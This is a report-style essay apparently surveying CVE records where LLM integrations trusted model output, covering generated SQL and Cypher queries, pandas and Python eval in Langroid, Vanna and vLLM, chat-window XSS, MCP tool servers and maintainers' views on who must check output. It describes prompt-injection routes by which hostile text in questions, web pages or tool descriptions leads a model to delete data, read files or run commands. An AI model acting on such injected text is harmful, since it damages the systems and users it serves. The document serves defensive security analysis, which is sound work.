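This works because the developer has already decided what the database will do, and the user only supplies a value. In GraphCypherQAChain, the model writes a new query for each question, because the developer can't predict whether a question will need a count, an average or a list. The user's text therefore influences the whole query.

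A developer could ask the model to write a statement with placeholders and list the values separately. That would stop an apostrophe in a surname from breaking the statement, but it would not stop an attacker who can influence the model. The attacker can get the model to write a different statement, and the database will run it with its placeholders handled correctly.

LlamaIndex, an open-source framework for connecting models to data, has features that turn questions into SQL. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-12* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives a simple example of how an attacker can exploit them. The attacker asks in ordinary English to delete a table of students. The request contains no SQL syntax for a filter to catch. The model translates it correctly, and the database receives a valid statement that looks the same as one from an administrator.

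Conventional SQL injection makes a program misread a value as a command. In the student example, every part of the program interprets the request correctly, but the person making it has no right to delete the table. Escaping special characters or separating data from commands cannot prevent this, because neither checks what the person is authorized to do.

Parameterised queries become useful again if the developer writes a fixed set of statements and the model only chooses one and fills in the values. Users can then ask only the kinds of question the developer foresaw, which removes much of the appeal of asking in plain language. The program also has to check the values, because even a safe statement for looking up a customer's orders will return the wrong customer's orders if the model supplies the wrong name.

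### What database permissions can do

The database applies permissions to every query after the model has written it, so it makes no difference how an attacker persuaded the model to write it. Permissions can limit each of the main harms from a generated query, but each restriction still leaves some harm possible.

| Possible harm | Restriction on the database account | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
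| Changing or deleting data | Read-only access | Reading everything the account can see |
| Reading sensitive data | Access only to the tables the feature needs | Reading sensitive details in those tables |
| Reading another customer's data | Row-level security, which filters rows by user | Exploiting mistakes in the filtering rules |
| Reaching files on the server | No administrative rights | Exploiting flaws in the database software |

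A read-only account is the easiest of these to set up and suits most question-answering tools, because answering a question should never require changing the data. Vanna recommends one for most data analysis. A read-only account would have prevented the deletions in both the LangChain record and the student example, but it does not keep data confidential.

Row-level security can protect confidentiality only if the database can distinguish between users. If a chatbot uses one shared account for everybody, the application has to pass each user's identity to the database. That identity has to come from the login rather than the conversation, because an attacker could tell the model to use another name. Vanna's starter web interfaces have no login, so a developer would have to add one before row-level security could filter data by user.

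Some projects also check the query before sending it. ArangoDB's similar chain for its own graph database has one option that raises an error if it detects write operations and another that returns the query without running it. Both are off by default. The write check depends on the program recognising every way to write data. With a read-only account, the database itself blocks writes, and it already has to interpret the query in order to run it.

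LangChain's guide *Build a Question Answering application over a Graph Database* describes the risks of running model-generated queries as inherent. LangChain expects narrow permissions to reduce these risks but not eliminate them.

### FinanceChatLlamaPack

LlamaIndex distributed FinanceChatLlamaPack as a ready-made package for chatting about financial data. Its database agent had a function, `run_sql_query`, that ran SQL queries. The design was safe only if the agent never produced a query that did more than look up figures.

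MITRE's *SQL Injection to RCE in run-llama/llama_index* (2025) describes how an attacker who could run arbitrary SQL could also run code on the server, which is known as remote code execution (RCE). The attacker could do this through PostgreSQL's facility for storing large objects, an ordinary part of that widely used database system. The model only had to write a query, but SQL gave access to much more than the financial tables. The extent of that access would have depended heavily on the database account's permissions.

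The description does not mention a model or a prompt. A reader can guess from the names of the package and the agent that a model wrote the SQL, but someone searching vulnerability records for prompt injection would probably miss this entry.

Two other records also show how easily running a query can turn into running code. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12911* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another LlamaIndex feature in which a prompt injection could lead to SQL that created files. Tenable's *CVE-2024-21513* describes a LangChain chain that treated values returned from a database as code. The scorer of that flaw noted that a legitimate user of the chain could query the database anyway, and that the new harm was to the operating system. The scorer therefore regarded running queries through the model as normal use and only running code through it as the vulnerability.

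LlamaIndex resolved the FinanceChatLlamaPack flaw by withdrawing the package. According to GitHub's *GHSA-x48g-hm9c-ww42* (2025), it stopped officially supporting the package, removed it from the documentation and moved it to a branch for stale packages. This makes new installations less likely but doesn't change the code for anyone who already had the package.

The published records disagree about which versions are affected. GitHub lists versions of the package up to 0.3.0 as vulnerable, but INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12909* (2025) gives 0.3.0 as the version with the fix. INCIBE's description also lists the main LlamaIndex repository as affected up to version 0.12.3, while its list of affected products includes LlamaIndex only before 0.3.0. Somebody seems to have confused the version numbers of the small package with those of the whole framework. A scanner that used the product list could report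 LlamaIndex 0.12.3 as safe. When OSV published the flaw again in June 2026, as *PYSEC-2026-398* (2026), it still explained the fix by saying that LlamaIndex had withdrawn the package.

### LanceDocChatAgent

LanceDocChatAgent, part of the Python LLM framework Langroid, is designed to answer questions about a collection of documents, including questions that need a calculation. Suppose the documents are film reviews and a user asks for the average rating of crime films. According to Langroid's description of the design, the model writes a query plan with a filter (crime films), a rephrased question for searching the text, and a one-line calculation (the average). The calculation is an expression for pandas, a Python library for working with tables.

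Langroid evaluated that expression with pandas' `eval` function, which was safe only if the expression did nothing but summarise the table. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-46725 Detail*, an attacker could make the agent run malicious commands and compromise the machine it ran on. GitHub, which assigned the record, scored the vulnerability 8.1.

Langroid had two checks on the query plan, both intended to produce better answers. Its code rejected any calculation longer than one line, and the system in *lance_rag_task* included a second model-driven agent, the critic, which gave feedback on the plan and the result. But according to a comment in the code, the planning agent sought this feedback only after it had received an answer, when the calculation had already run. The critic could catch a plan that answered the wrong question, but its feedback came too late to prevent an attack.

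Version 0.53.15 added a security check before the calculation. According to Langroid's *Code Injection Protection with full_eval Flag*, the check breaks the expression into its parts, permits only operations on an allowlist, rejects dangerous arguments, limits nesting depth and blocks access to anything except the table. Averages, sorting and grouping still work. The same change fixed a related flaw in TableChatAgent, which answers questions about tables.

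Developers can turn the check off with the `full_eval` setting. Langroid advises them to do so only if they need the full range of pandas operations, control the environment and take no input from users or external systems. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025), the record for TableChatAgent, likewise describes the danger as arising when the input is untrusted, as in a public-facing application.

After the fix, Langroid no longer depended on every expression from the model being harmless, but it still depended on this for any expression that the model could build from the permitted operations. NVD describes the change only as addressing "the most common attack vectors".

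### Three records from 2026

Vanna is the clearest case of a repeated flaw. In March 2026, almost two years after the first record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4511* (2026) reported an injection flaw involving `exec` in Vanna's "legacy" code folder. Lutra Security's *vanna-ai vanna legacy exec injection* (2026) lists versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 as affected. The original report of the new flaw, VulDB's *vanna.ai vanna 2.0.2 Remote command execution* (2026), describes the same path as before, in which a prompt injection adds Python to the charting code and Vanna runs it. Both flaws rest on the same assumption, that a request for a chart produces only a chart. The vendor did not respond to the person who reported the new flaw.

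The 2026 flaw has much lower severity scores than the 2024 one, although both reportedly let an attacker run arbitrary commands on the server. Lutra Security lists a score of 5.3 for the 2026 flaw and INCIBE lists 2.1, both on the same version of the scoring system. The 2024 flaw scored 8.1 on an older version. The people who scored the 2026 flaw assumed that an attacker would need some existing access and could do only limited damage.

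The query problem recurred in Flowise, an open-source tool for assembling LLM applications from visual blocks, one of which is also named GraphCypherQAChain. GitLab's *GHSA-28g4-38q8-3cwc* (2026), from April, warns that attackers could use this block to read, change or delete data in a connected Neo4j graph database. Its description resembles that of an ordinary injection flaw, attributing the problem to a lack of "proper sanitization" of user input. Corgea's *Flowise*, a security company's copy of the advisory, also lists a connected chat model among the conditions for an attack. If the model writes the query, sanitising the user's question will not help much, for the same reason it would not have helped with the student table.

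Langroid's July record concerns `full_eval`, the setting that turns its checks off. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026), Langroid still tried to restrict what an expression could reach when the setting was on, but the restriction was incomplete and an attacker could run commands on the host. Version 0.65.2 fixed this. The flaw scored 10 out of 10, although Langroid's documentation had already warned that the setting removed all protection. A developer who believed the documentation would have used the setting only with trusted input and been in less danger than the score suggests.

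Langroid now checked the model's calculation by default, but developers could skip the checks if they decided their input was safe enough. That option rests on a weaker form of the original assumption. LlamaIndex's PandasQueryEngine, another feature that ran generated pandas code, also received a second CVE after its first fix.

### What the designs took for granted

The calculator and chart features relied on the model to return only output that fit the feature's purpose. A developer who writes a calculator naturally expects arithmetic and sees arithmetic during testing, but Python will run any valid code the model returns. The fixes to LLMMathChain and LanceDocChatAgent restricted what could run, either by replacing a general interpreter with one for mathematics or by listing the permitted operations.

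Other developers offered generated charts without assuming that the model would write only charting code. Vizro-AI, an open-source tool, lets the generated code use only certain packages and built-in functions, and blocks various operations for reading and writing files. Its developers also advise users in the documentation to run the code in an isolated environment. These restrictions might still have gaps.

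Vanna also relied on its prompts for more protection than they could give. JFrog presents its attack as a way around the prompt's instructions and rightly warns developers not to treat such instructions as an infallible defence, but Vanna's were hardly a defence to begin with. The charting prompt asked for Python without explanations, which harmful code could also satisfy. The SQL prompt, as JFrog observes, contained few prohibitions and mostly aimed at getting a valid query. The developers seem to have written these prompts to make the output usable, so even a model that followed them perfectly could have produced something dangerous.

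Whether or not the developers had an attacker in mind, no other part of the program limited the model to charts.

Several designs also make sense only if the person asking is the person at risk. Someone who runs Vanna on their own laptop, with their own data, gains nothing by tricking it into deleting files they could delete anyway. Vanna's description of its default settings as suitable for a personal assistant is consistent with this assumption. The assumption fails when the same code runs on a server for other people, because the user writes the question and the server's owner suffers the damage. Vanna made this kind of deployment easy. JFrog notes that it came with support for web servers and Slack bots as well as personal notebooks.

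Even on a personal laptop, the assumption can fail if a table or document written by somebody else contains an indirect prompt injection. Advice to turn off protection only for trusted users would not cover this case. Langroid's condition is better because it also excludes input from external systems, but a developer has to remember that a document counts as input.

### When running generated code is the purpose

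LLMMathChain and Vanna ran generated Python for convenience. LangChain could replace it with a mathematical evaluator and get the same test score, and Vanna could draw charts by fixed rules. LanceDocChatAgent is similar, since Langroid says its allowlist covers most common pandas operations. The most effective fix for such features is to stop running general-purpose code, and users may hardly notice the change.

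The two database features are different, because people installed them to answer open-ended questions with generated queries. A developer could not remove those queries without removing the feature. But these tools only needed to read data, so a developer could still deny them permission to change it or to access the server's files.

Tools that exist to run whatever code a model writes, such as a general Python interpreter for an agent, are the hardest cases, because an allowlist short enough to be safe would defeat their purpose. The 2023 commit message for LLMMathChain distinguished it from LangChain's more permissive tools, which it suggested would need some combination of a sanitiser, a restricted form of Python and a container without special privileges. NVIDIA similarly advises developers to sanitise where possible but to use a sandbox where necessary, because filters on generated code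 can be bypassed. It rates the risk as high when the code runs alongside the application without a sandbox, medium in a container on the same machine and low on a separate machine.

LangChain's contributors discussed such measures at length in three threads that Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes. They considered restricted Python, containers and WebAssembly, a format that can run programs in isolation. Each discussion ended with a reply from an automated assistant. MITRE's record for LLMMathChain also cites one of the threads, a general discussion of security concerns.

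## Cases in which model output was displayed, parsed or turned into tool calls

In the other 14 of the 41 cases that Ma and colleagues identified, a program displayed the model's output, parsed it, or used it to choose a tool and fill in the tool's arguments. Most of the developers probably never meant to execute anything the model wrote. When a program only has to show text in a chat window or turn it into numbers and lists, it is easier to overlook that the text can trigger actions.

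### Markup in a chat window

A browser receives a web page as HTML, which is text with tags in angle brackets. Some tags format the text, such as `<b>` for bold, and others load images or contain scripts that the browser runs. If a chat program inserts a model's reply into the page unchanged, the browser cannot distinguish the model's tags from the developers' and will run scripts from either.

Escaping prevents this by replacing special characters with codes. The browser receives `&lt;` instead of `<` and displays an angle bracket without treating it as the start of a tag. Escaping is useful even when nobody is attacking, because someone who asks a model how to write a web page wants to see the tags in the answer.

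Escaping every tag would also remove the formatting, and people expect headings, tables and links in a chat reply. Models usually write these in Markdown, a simple notation that the program converts into HTML. A program that displays formatted replies therefore needs a sanitiser, which keeps harmless tags and removes the rest. It is safest to run the sanitiser just before display, because any later conversion could create new, unchecked tags.

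NVD's *CVE-2024-1602* describes a stored cross-site scripting flaw in lollms-webui, an open-source web interface for chatting with language models. In this type of flaw, the application saves the attacker's script and the user's browser can run it again later. The entry attributes the flaw to "inadequate sanitization and validation of model output data". The design was safe only if the model's replies never contained code that the browser would run, whatever the model had read beforehand.

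On many websites, the damage would have been limited to what the user could do in the browser, but lollms-webui also had an endpoint, an address within the application, that ran code on request. The injected script ran inside the application's own page, so it could send requests to that endpoint. The model's reply could therefore cause code to run even though no part of the chat display passed it to an interpreter. The title of MITRE's official record, *CVE-2024-1602* (2024), describes the flaw as cross-site scripting that leads to remote code execution.

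NVD's description implies that the remedy is to sanitise and validate the output. Protecting the endpoint would also have helped, for example by requiring confirmation that a script in the page could not give. The endpoint's design relied on a separate assumption, that any request from the page came from the user.

### Checking the input but not the output

MITRE's catalogue entry on unvalidated AI output gives one real example. A graphical interface for ChatGPT validated its input but did not properly sanitise or validate the model's output, which led to cross-site scripting. This is probably CVE-2024-3402 in ChuanhuChatGPT, a similar display flaw that Ma and colleagues examined.

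MITRE's example is better evidence about trust than most records, because the developers had evidently considered that text from users might be unsafe but did not apply the same caution to text from the model. Filtering user input is not enough, because the model writes new text. A user can ask for a web page in ordinary words, which contain no tags for an input filter to catch, and the model will supply the tags. The request to delete a table of students got past SQL filters in the same way.

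ChuanhuChatGPT displayed its messages with a component from Gradio, an open-source library for building web interfaces. The component could sanitise messages, but Ma and colleagues found that the application had this protection switched off. The developers may have needed it off because the application wrapped some messages in its own HTML, which a sanitiser might have removed. Their patch restored sanitising at the final display step, so it covers every message.

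### vLLM's tool-call parser

Many applications let a model call tools, which are software functions such as a weather lookup. The model can only produce text, so it writes the tool's name and arguments in an agreed format. A parser then converts that text into structured data. vLLM, an open-source program for running models on a server, has separate parsers for different model families because their formats differ.

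If a weather tool takes a number of days, the parser has to turn the character "3" in the model's output into the number 3. Normally it can find the argument's type in the tool's definition. When the type was missing or unfamiliar, the parser for Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from Alibaba, passed the argument to `eval`, a Python function that evaluates any expression it receives.

`eval` is convenient because it converts numbers, lists and dictionaries without knowing the type in advance. But a Python expression can also call functions, including ones that run commands on the server. The parser was safe only if the arguments contained nothing but data, and the expected format marked where each argument began and ended without restricting its contents. Python's narrower `ast.literal_eval` function accepts plain values and rejects function calls.

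*ghsa-79j6-g2m3-jgfw*, the copy of the GitHub advisory held by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), gives three conditions for the flaw: the operator had to enable tool calling, the operator had to select this parser, and the argument had to lack a recognised type. The operator may not have controlled the argument's type, since the program that calls vLLM normally sends the tool definitions with the prompt.

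The cloud security company Wiz, in *CVE-2025-9141*, scores the flaw 8.8 and describes the potential attackers as authenticated users. Red Hat, in its own *CVE-2025-9141*, does not rate the flaw critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials. This is reasonable if the attacker calls the server directly. The login would protect less if a legitimate user's program gave the model a web page written by a stranger, because the stranger would not need an account.

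The flaw was also hard for application developers to guard against. vLLM converts the tool call and returns it to the calling program, which decides whether to run the tool. A harmful expression would run on the vLLM server before the program received the call, so reviewing every call would not have stopped it, even if the tools themselves were harmless.

According to Wiz, the project merged the parser in July 2025, and the flaw was disclosed and patched on 20 August. CIRCL lists 0.10.0 as the first affected version and 0.10.1.1 as the fixed one. Wiz labels the flaw CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data, which is also the label for the Transformers flaw involving a malicious model file.

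### A file reader and a Jira tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting LLM applications to outside tools and data. An application called the host describes an MCP server's tools to the model, sends the model's tool calls to the server and returns the results.

The host may have many tools, so the model's output determines both which one it calls and which arguments it passes. Acting on that output is safe only if the tool and arguments match what the user wants, or if the tool cannot do much harm.

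The MCP server mcp-markdownify-server converts PDFs, images, audio and web pages into Markdown. *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties* (2025), a notice from the security company Snyk, describes a flaw that a Snyk researcher found in the server's `get-markdown-file` tool. An attacker could write a prompt that, once the host accessed it, would let the host read any file on the machine running the server. The prompt might be in a web page that the user had asked the model to summarise.

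The path to a private file is as valid an argument as the path to meeting notes, and the tool correctly opened the file at the path it received. The mistake was to assume that the user wanted the model to have that file. Opening it gives the model the contents, and whether they can then leave the machine depends partly on the host's other tools.

When Snyk published its notice on 28 May 2025, the fix was in the project's main branch but not yet in a release, so anyone who installed the published package still got the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025), last updated in July 2026, lists only versions before 1.0.0 as vulnerable.

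A file-reading tool must still read files after a fix, so a developer can only limit which ones, commonly by restricting it to a folder the user has chosen. The model could still open the wrong file in that folder, but not a password file elsewhere on the machine.

Mattermost's AI plugin had a tool for Jira, a system companies use to track tasks and software bugs. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-31363* (2025), the plugin did not restrict domains, so a logged-in user could extract data from any server the victim could reach. This could include a company's internal servers, some of which may give information to anyone on the same network.

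The Jira tool was designed as if requests for Jira data would go to a legitimate Jira server. There was less reason to let the model choose the server than there is to let it choose a file in a file-reading tool. Most companies have only one or a few Jira addresses, so an administrator could set them in advance and the model could supply just the task number or search terms. CIRCL lists Mattermost versions 10.6.0, 10.5.1, 10.4.3 and 9.11.10 as unaffected, so users of the older release lines could get the fix without moving to the newest one.

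### Tool arguments in shell commands

ios-simulator-mcp lets a model operate Apple's iPhone simulator, which programmers use to test apps. Its `ui_tap` tool taps the simulated screen at a given point. create-mcp-server-stdio is a starter kit for writing MCP servers, and its `which-app-on-port` tool finds out which program is using a network port. Both tools pasted their arguments into a line of text and sent it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands.

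Some characters have special meanings in a shell, such as ending one command and starting another, so an argument containing them could add an unwanted command. CIRCL's *ghsa-6f6r-m9pv-67jw* (2025), on the simulator server, and OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025), on the starter kit, describe almost the same attack, in which someone tricks the model into calling the tool with such an argument and the added command runs on the machine that hosts the server.

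The standard remedy works well here. Both servers run on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser, and used its `exec` function. Node.js also has `execFile`, which takes the program's name and a separate list of arguments, and by default doesn't start a shell to interpret them. OSV recommends `execFile` for the starter kit and lists 0.0.13 as the fixed version.

`execFile` protects commands roughly as parameterised queries protect database queries, by keeping values separate from the command. This was possible in these two servers because the developer had written the command and the model only supplied values. Parameterised queries could not protect GraphCypherQAChain because the model wrote the whole query.

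The advisory for ios-simulator-mcp names only `ui_tap`, but the project's maintainer, joshuayoes, writes in *v1.3.3* that the fix covered eight tools. The release replaced `exec` with `execFile` and added a marker that separates options from values in the command. It also checks the format of device identifiers and limits the length of text and file paths. It came out on 20 June 2025, six days before the advisory.

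These changes make the server treat an argument as an argument, but they cannot establish that the user wanted the action. An injected instruction could still make a model tap a delete button in a test app. That hardly matters in a simulator, but the same problem could be serious in a tool that sends email or pays invoices.

GitHub rated the simulator flaw moderate and the starter-kit flaw critical, with a score of 9.3. In rating the starter kit, the scorer assumed an easy network attack that required no account and no user action. In rating the simulator, the scorer assumed a difficult local attack that required some existing access and the user's participation. The descriptions of the two attacks do not explain why these assumptions differ.

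Judging by the code quoted in the advisories, the simulator flaw may have been easier to exploit. The starter kit defines the port as a number, and MCP's TypeScript library is designed to reject arguments of the wrong type before the tool runs. If that check worked, text with shell characters should never have reached the command. But in the simulator server, two of the four arguments were free text.

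Replacing `exec` in the starter kit was still sensible because developers copy starter kits. A developer who copied the pattern but used a text argument would have had the flaw without the accidental protection. Anyone who had already built a server from the old kit would probably have to replace `exec` by hand.

### Whom the author of a tool server trusts

Shifat and colleagues use the starter-kit advisory to illustrate a chain of failures in which a hostile prompt influences the tool's arguments, weak output handling leaves them unconstrained, and the system passes them to something that executes them. They find the same route from prompt to tool to command in the simulator advisory. Their account describes the attack fairly, but it does not show that the developer of either project trusted a model.

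A tool server normally receives a tool name and arguments from the host, not directly from the model. The request can look the same whether a model chose the arguments, a person typed them or a test script generated them, so a developer could write a working tool server with hardly any thought about language models.

Code that pastes tool-call arguments into a shell command is safe only if every argument is harmless there, whatever its developer assumed. Many hosts ask the user to approve tool calls, so a developer might reasonably think the user has agreed to each one.

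OSV refers to "untrusted user input", CIRCL to "LLM exposed user input", and joshuayoes to "user-provided" inputs and arguments. All three attribute the arguments to the user, even though the model normally writes them. This could mean that the maintainer regarded the user as the caller, or it could just be the usual wording for command injection.

It is also risky to read an advisory as the maintainer's own account. The security researcher Liran Tal disclosed both flaws, and the advisories share most of their wording. The simulator advisory mentions `ps`, a command that the starter kit's tool runs but `ui_tap` does not. Somebody apparently reused a description of a general type of flaw without adapting every detail.

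The way the server receives requests is better evidence of the model's role in the attack. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54994*, the starter kit uses `StdioServerTransport`, so the server exchanges messages with the program that started it. An outsider normally cannot send it requests directly, so the attacker needs the model to produce the harmful argument. If a developer put the same tool on a network server without a login, an attacker could call it directly, and the flaw would no longer count as LLM-in-the-loop.

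GitLab's *CVE-2026-2178* (February 2026) reports command injection in xcode-mcp-server, a tool server for Apple's programming software, through an argument to a component that runs a debugger. GitLab says an attacker could launch the attack remotely, but the description mentions neither a model nor a prompt. An attack through a model is plausible because the server exists for models to use, but counting this as a case of trusted model output would be a guess. The project has no numbered releases, and GitLab identifies the fix by its code change.

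Not every advisory for an agent framework involves trust in model output. OSV's *GHSA-9q28-ghcr-c4x3* (May 2026) concerns a function in PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, that could write files outside the intended folder when unpacking archives. An attack using a crafted archive does not need a model, so this record does not show such trust. In MoviePilot's 2026 record, by contrast, the model could call the tool that ran commands.

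### A safeguard in Visual Studio Code

The developers of GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code had already added a security feature, but an attacker could bypass it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-62453* (2025) does not name the feature.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-62453*, the official record with Microsoft as its source, has both the CWE-1426 label and CWE-693, the label for a failed protection mechanism. The labels suggest that the software had a safeguard and that model output could get around it. The developers may have relied on the safeguard to stop anything dangerous, rather than assuming the output was harmless.

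GCVE lists Visual Studio Code versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.105.0 as affected. Version 1.0 came out in 2016, years before Copilot, so the start of that range is presumably a default and doesn't show how long the flaw existed.

All these records are hard to find by label. Ma and colleagues report that four injection labels (CWE-94, CWE-89, CWE-74 and CWE-77) cover 65.9% of their 41 cases. A search for those four would miss the file reader, the simulator server, Mattermost's Jira tool, the Visual Studio Code flaw and, under the label Wiz gives it, the vLLM parser.

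### What the output had the authority to do

The table compares the cases whose records point to model output or a prompt. "Authority" here means what the output could cause the software to do, and with whose access.

| Software | Authority the output could gain | Trust assumption | Fix or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| lollms-webui | The user's browser session, and through it code execution | A reply is inert text | Sanitise and validate output, as the description implies |
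| ChuanhuChatGPT | The user's browser session | A reply is inert text | Sanitising restored at the display step |
| vLLM | Code execution on the model server | Text in the expected format holds only data | Version 0.10.1.1 |
| mcp-markdownify-server | Reading files on the server's machine | The user wants the model to have the file | Version 1.0.0 |
| Mattermost's Jira tool | Requests to servers that the victim can reach | The address is a legitimate Jira server | Versions 10.6.0, 10.5.1, 10.4.3 and 9.11.10 |
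| create-mcp-server-stdio | Shell commands on the server's machine | The argument is only a port number | Version 0.0.13; OSV recommends `execFile` |
| ios-simulator-mcp | Shell commands on the server's machine | The arguments only describe a tap | `execFile` and stricter checks in version 1.3.3 |
| Visual Studio Code and Copilot | Bypassing a security feature | The safeguard stops dangerous output | Version 1.105.0 |

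The intended use of the output was a poor guide to the possible damage. In lollms-webui, a displayed reply could lead to code execution, while the flaw in the file-reading tool only allowed reading files. The vLLM parser did not need to run anything, but its fallback gave the output as much power as Vanna's chart feature did. MITRE similarly notes that the impact of unvalidated output from an agent depends on what the agent's tools can access.

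These records also don't make clear whether the developers knew how much authority they were giving the model. A developer who writes a file-reading tool knows that the model will be able to read files. But the developer of the vLLM parser may have been thinking only about data types, and the developers of lollms-webui may never have considered the chat display and the code endpoint together. I would hesitate to call either a decision to trust the model.

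 Calling it an unexamined assumption fits the evidence better.

Display and parsing flaws are, at least in principle, easier to fix completely than flaws in tool calls. A chat reply does not need to run scripts and a tool argument does not need to run Python, so developers can remove that authority with little loss to users. A tool call has to keep some authority or the tool is useless. Developers can limit which folders or domains a tool can reach and what form its arguments take, but the model's output still determines which of the remaining actions the tool performs.

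Checking that choice requires knowing what the user asked for. The tool server usually receives only the call, while the host has the conversation and can show the user the full arguments before the call runs. The host is therefore better placed to check whether the user wants the action, and the server to limit what any call can do. A server author who leaves both jobs to the host is relying on someone else's software, which the author may never have seen.

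## What maintainers said about who must check the output

The author of a tool server can leave checks to the host program, and library authors can similarly leave them to the people who build on the library. Some maintainers have stated their views on this in security policies, documentation, code comments and replies to people who reported flaws. Most of them knew that model output could be dangerous and thought that whoever deploys the library should contain it.

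### LangChain

After several of its components had received CVE records, LangChain (2023) explained in a blog post that July that a model might produce output that is unsafe to pass to another system, such as code that deletes every file, either by mistake or because of prompt injection. The team moved the components with CVEs into a separate experimental package. In that package's introduction, LangChain warned that some of the code could be dangerous outside a sandbox, and that code without a security notice was not necessarily safe.

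In its 2024 bounty rules, LangChain referred researchers to guidelines that distinguish vulnerabilities from "developer responsibility". It paid nothing for reports about the experimental package, but would mark those reports as "interesting or waste of time" and publish them.

LangChain's *Security policy* now advises developers to assume that a model will use any access its credentials allow. If a database account can delete data, they should expect the model to delete some. The policy gives this advice because models, like people, make mistakes. It does not mention prompt injection, though the advice also applies to it.

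LangChain is more explicit in the rules for its reporting programme on the bounty platform Intigriti. As of December 2026, LangChain tells researchers that manipulated models and harmful output are not vulnerabilities "on their own", because guarding against them is not a framework's job. It accepts a prompt injection report only if the injection exploits a flaw in the framework's own code.

Whether the framework has such a flaw depends on the feature's purpose. A call to `exec` is probably a flaw in a calculator, but not in a tool that developers install to run Python.

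By early December, LangChain had accepted 25 of the 190 reports it received through the programme. The reports cover every kind of flaw, so the low acceptance rate doesn't show how often LangChain rejected a report because it concerned model output.

### LlamaIndex

LlamaIndex's developers warned about the risk in a comment on a function that runs model-written Python: "There are definitely security holes with this approach, use with caution." The function is part of Evaporate, a feature that has a model write code to extract structured data from documents. *Exec on untrusted LLM output leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024), an advisory from the AI security company HiddenLayer, quotes the comment and explains that a web page with a hidden prompt could supply harmful code.

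The comment shows that somebody on the project recognised the danger and released the feature anyway. Few users would see the comment, since a developer could easily call Evaporate from their own program without ever opening the file that contained it.

LlamaIndex replied to HiddenLayer on 6 June 2024. According to a related advisory (HiddenLayer, 2024), LlamaIndex considered its experimental package exempt from CVEs because its problems were already known, and Evaporate exempt because it openly used `exec`. On this view, a risk that the developers have disclosed is part of the product. Researchers still kept reporting the risk, and huntr's list of bounty reports, *run-llama / llama_index*, includes one about Evaporate from January 2026 that was closed as a duplicate.

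Another exchange is known only from the reporter's side. In *Infrastructure Compromise*, Ponte (2026) describes telling LlamaIndex's maintainers in March 2026 that the software accepted file paths without checking them. According to Ponte, the maintainers marked the report "not applicable" and said security boundaries were the user's responsibility. A week later they deleted the code and described the change as cleanup. Ponte considers it a silent fix, though it could have been cleanup. Ponte presents the flaw as misplaced trust in model output, but the published demonstration passes the path directly to the function, with no model involved.

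### Vanna

Vanna's maintainer also left sandboxing to whoever offers the chart feature to others. In the *Hardening Guide*, the maintainer explains that arbitrary Python "may be necessary for chart creation", so allowing it was at least partly intentional.

The guide also lists the steps in Vanna's built-in web application. After the model writes a database query, a function named `is_sql_valid` checks whether the query should run, and developers can replace it with a stricter one. The list has no equivalent step for the Python chart code. The maintainer evidently thought a generated query might need checking, but the guide doesn't explain why the chart code has no similar check.

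The Hacker News (2024) reported that Vanna issued the guide after JFrog disclosed the flaw. The guide is therefore good evidence of the maintainer's view by then, but weak evidence of their view when they wrote the feature.

### Three possible beliefs

A maintainer who let model output run unchecked may never have considered that it could be hostile. Others may have relied on the model, the prompt or an input filter to prevent hostile output, or left the problem to the deployer. The public statements document some of these explanations much better than others.

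No maintainer of an open-source LLM integration appears to have written that they hadn't considered hostile output. This is unsurprising, because people can't warn about something they haven't thought of, and few later volunteer that they missed it.

The nearest example comes from commercial software. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes security tests that IBM researchers ran on two proprietary agent products in 2025. Afterwards, the researchers asked the development teams what protection had been in place. The developers had assumed that the company's cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it already hosted ordinary applications. But its monitoring did not flag an agent's malicious actions, since they came from a trusted internal service. One of the products, an assistant for fixing software bugs, did restrict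 which commands the model could run, so its developers had clearly given some thought to dangerous output.

There is slightly more evidence that developers relied on models and filters, but it comes from what they built, not from what they said. NVIDIA describes a library whose maintainers responded to a reported flaw by adding a security agent that used a language model to judge whether generated code was safe. They also provided a sandbox extension, so they may not have thought the model-based check was enough. The developers of ChuanhuChatGPT checked users' input but not the model's replies. JFrog describes the instructions in Vanna's prompt as a safeguard, but that is the reporter's interpretation. None of these maintainers is on record saying that a prompt, a filter or a well-trained model made the output safe to run.

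Maintainers often leave it to the deployer to check the output. PandasAI, a library for asking questions about data in plain language, is one example, along with LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vanna. PandasAI's *Privacy & Security* explains that the library runs Python written by the model and that malicious users might manipulate the model. It recommends a sandbox for applications open to such users.

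### Five reports in 2026

Maintainers gave similar answers to the five reports that Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) filed with four organisations for *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, and rejected all of them. The reports mostly concerned the model's input rather than its output. An MCP server supplies a description of each tool, which goes into the prompt, and a malicious server can hide instructions in that description.

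In one reply, LangChain said that its library passes on information exactly as received and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft answered that an attacker would have to control the MCP server, and that the documentation for AutoGen, its agent framework, describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which develops the Haystack framework, expected users to vet outside servers as they would any other outside service, but promised to make this clearer in its documentation. The maintainers of MCP's own software kit said the host should review tool calls.

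The second report to LangChain is more relevant to model output, because the model normally writes a tool's input. The report concerned a function that skipped the check on whether input to MCP tools had the expected structure, and it did so for all of them. LangChain closed the report because the function was working as intended.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that every layer passes responsibility to the next, and that LangChain passes it to the companies that provide models. The quoted replies don't support the claim about LangChain. In them, LangChain says only that the library isn't responsible. Its security policy assigns responsibility to application developers, who are supposed to restrict what the model can access.

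### The argument over defaults

The maintainers' case is strongest for tools that exist to run generated code. The user asked for the code to be run, and the deployer controls the machine and knows things the maintainers can't, such as whether the library is on a student's laptop or a bank's server and whose text is in the prompt.

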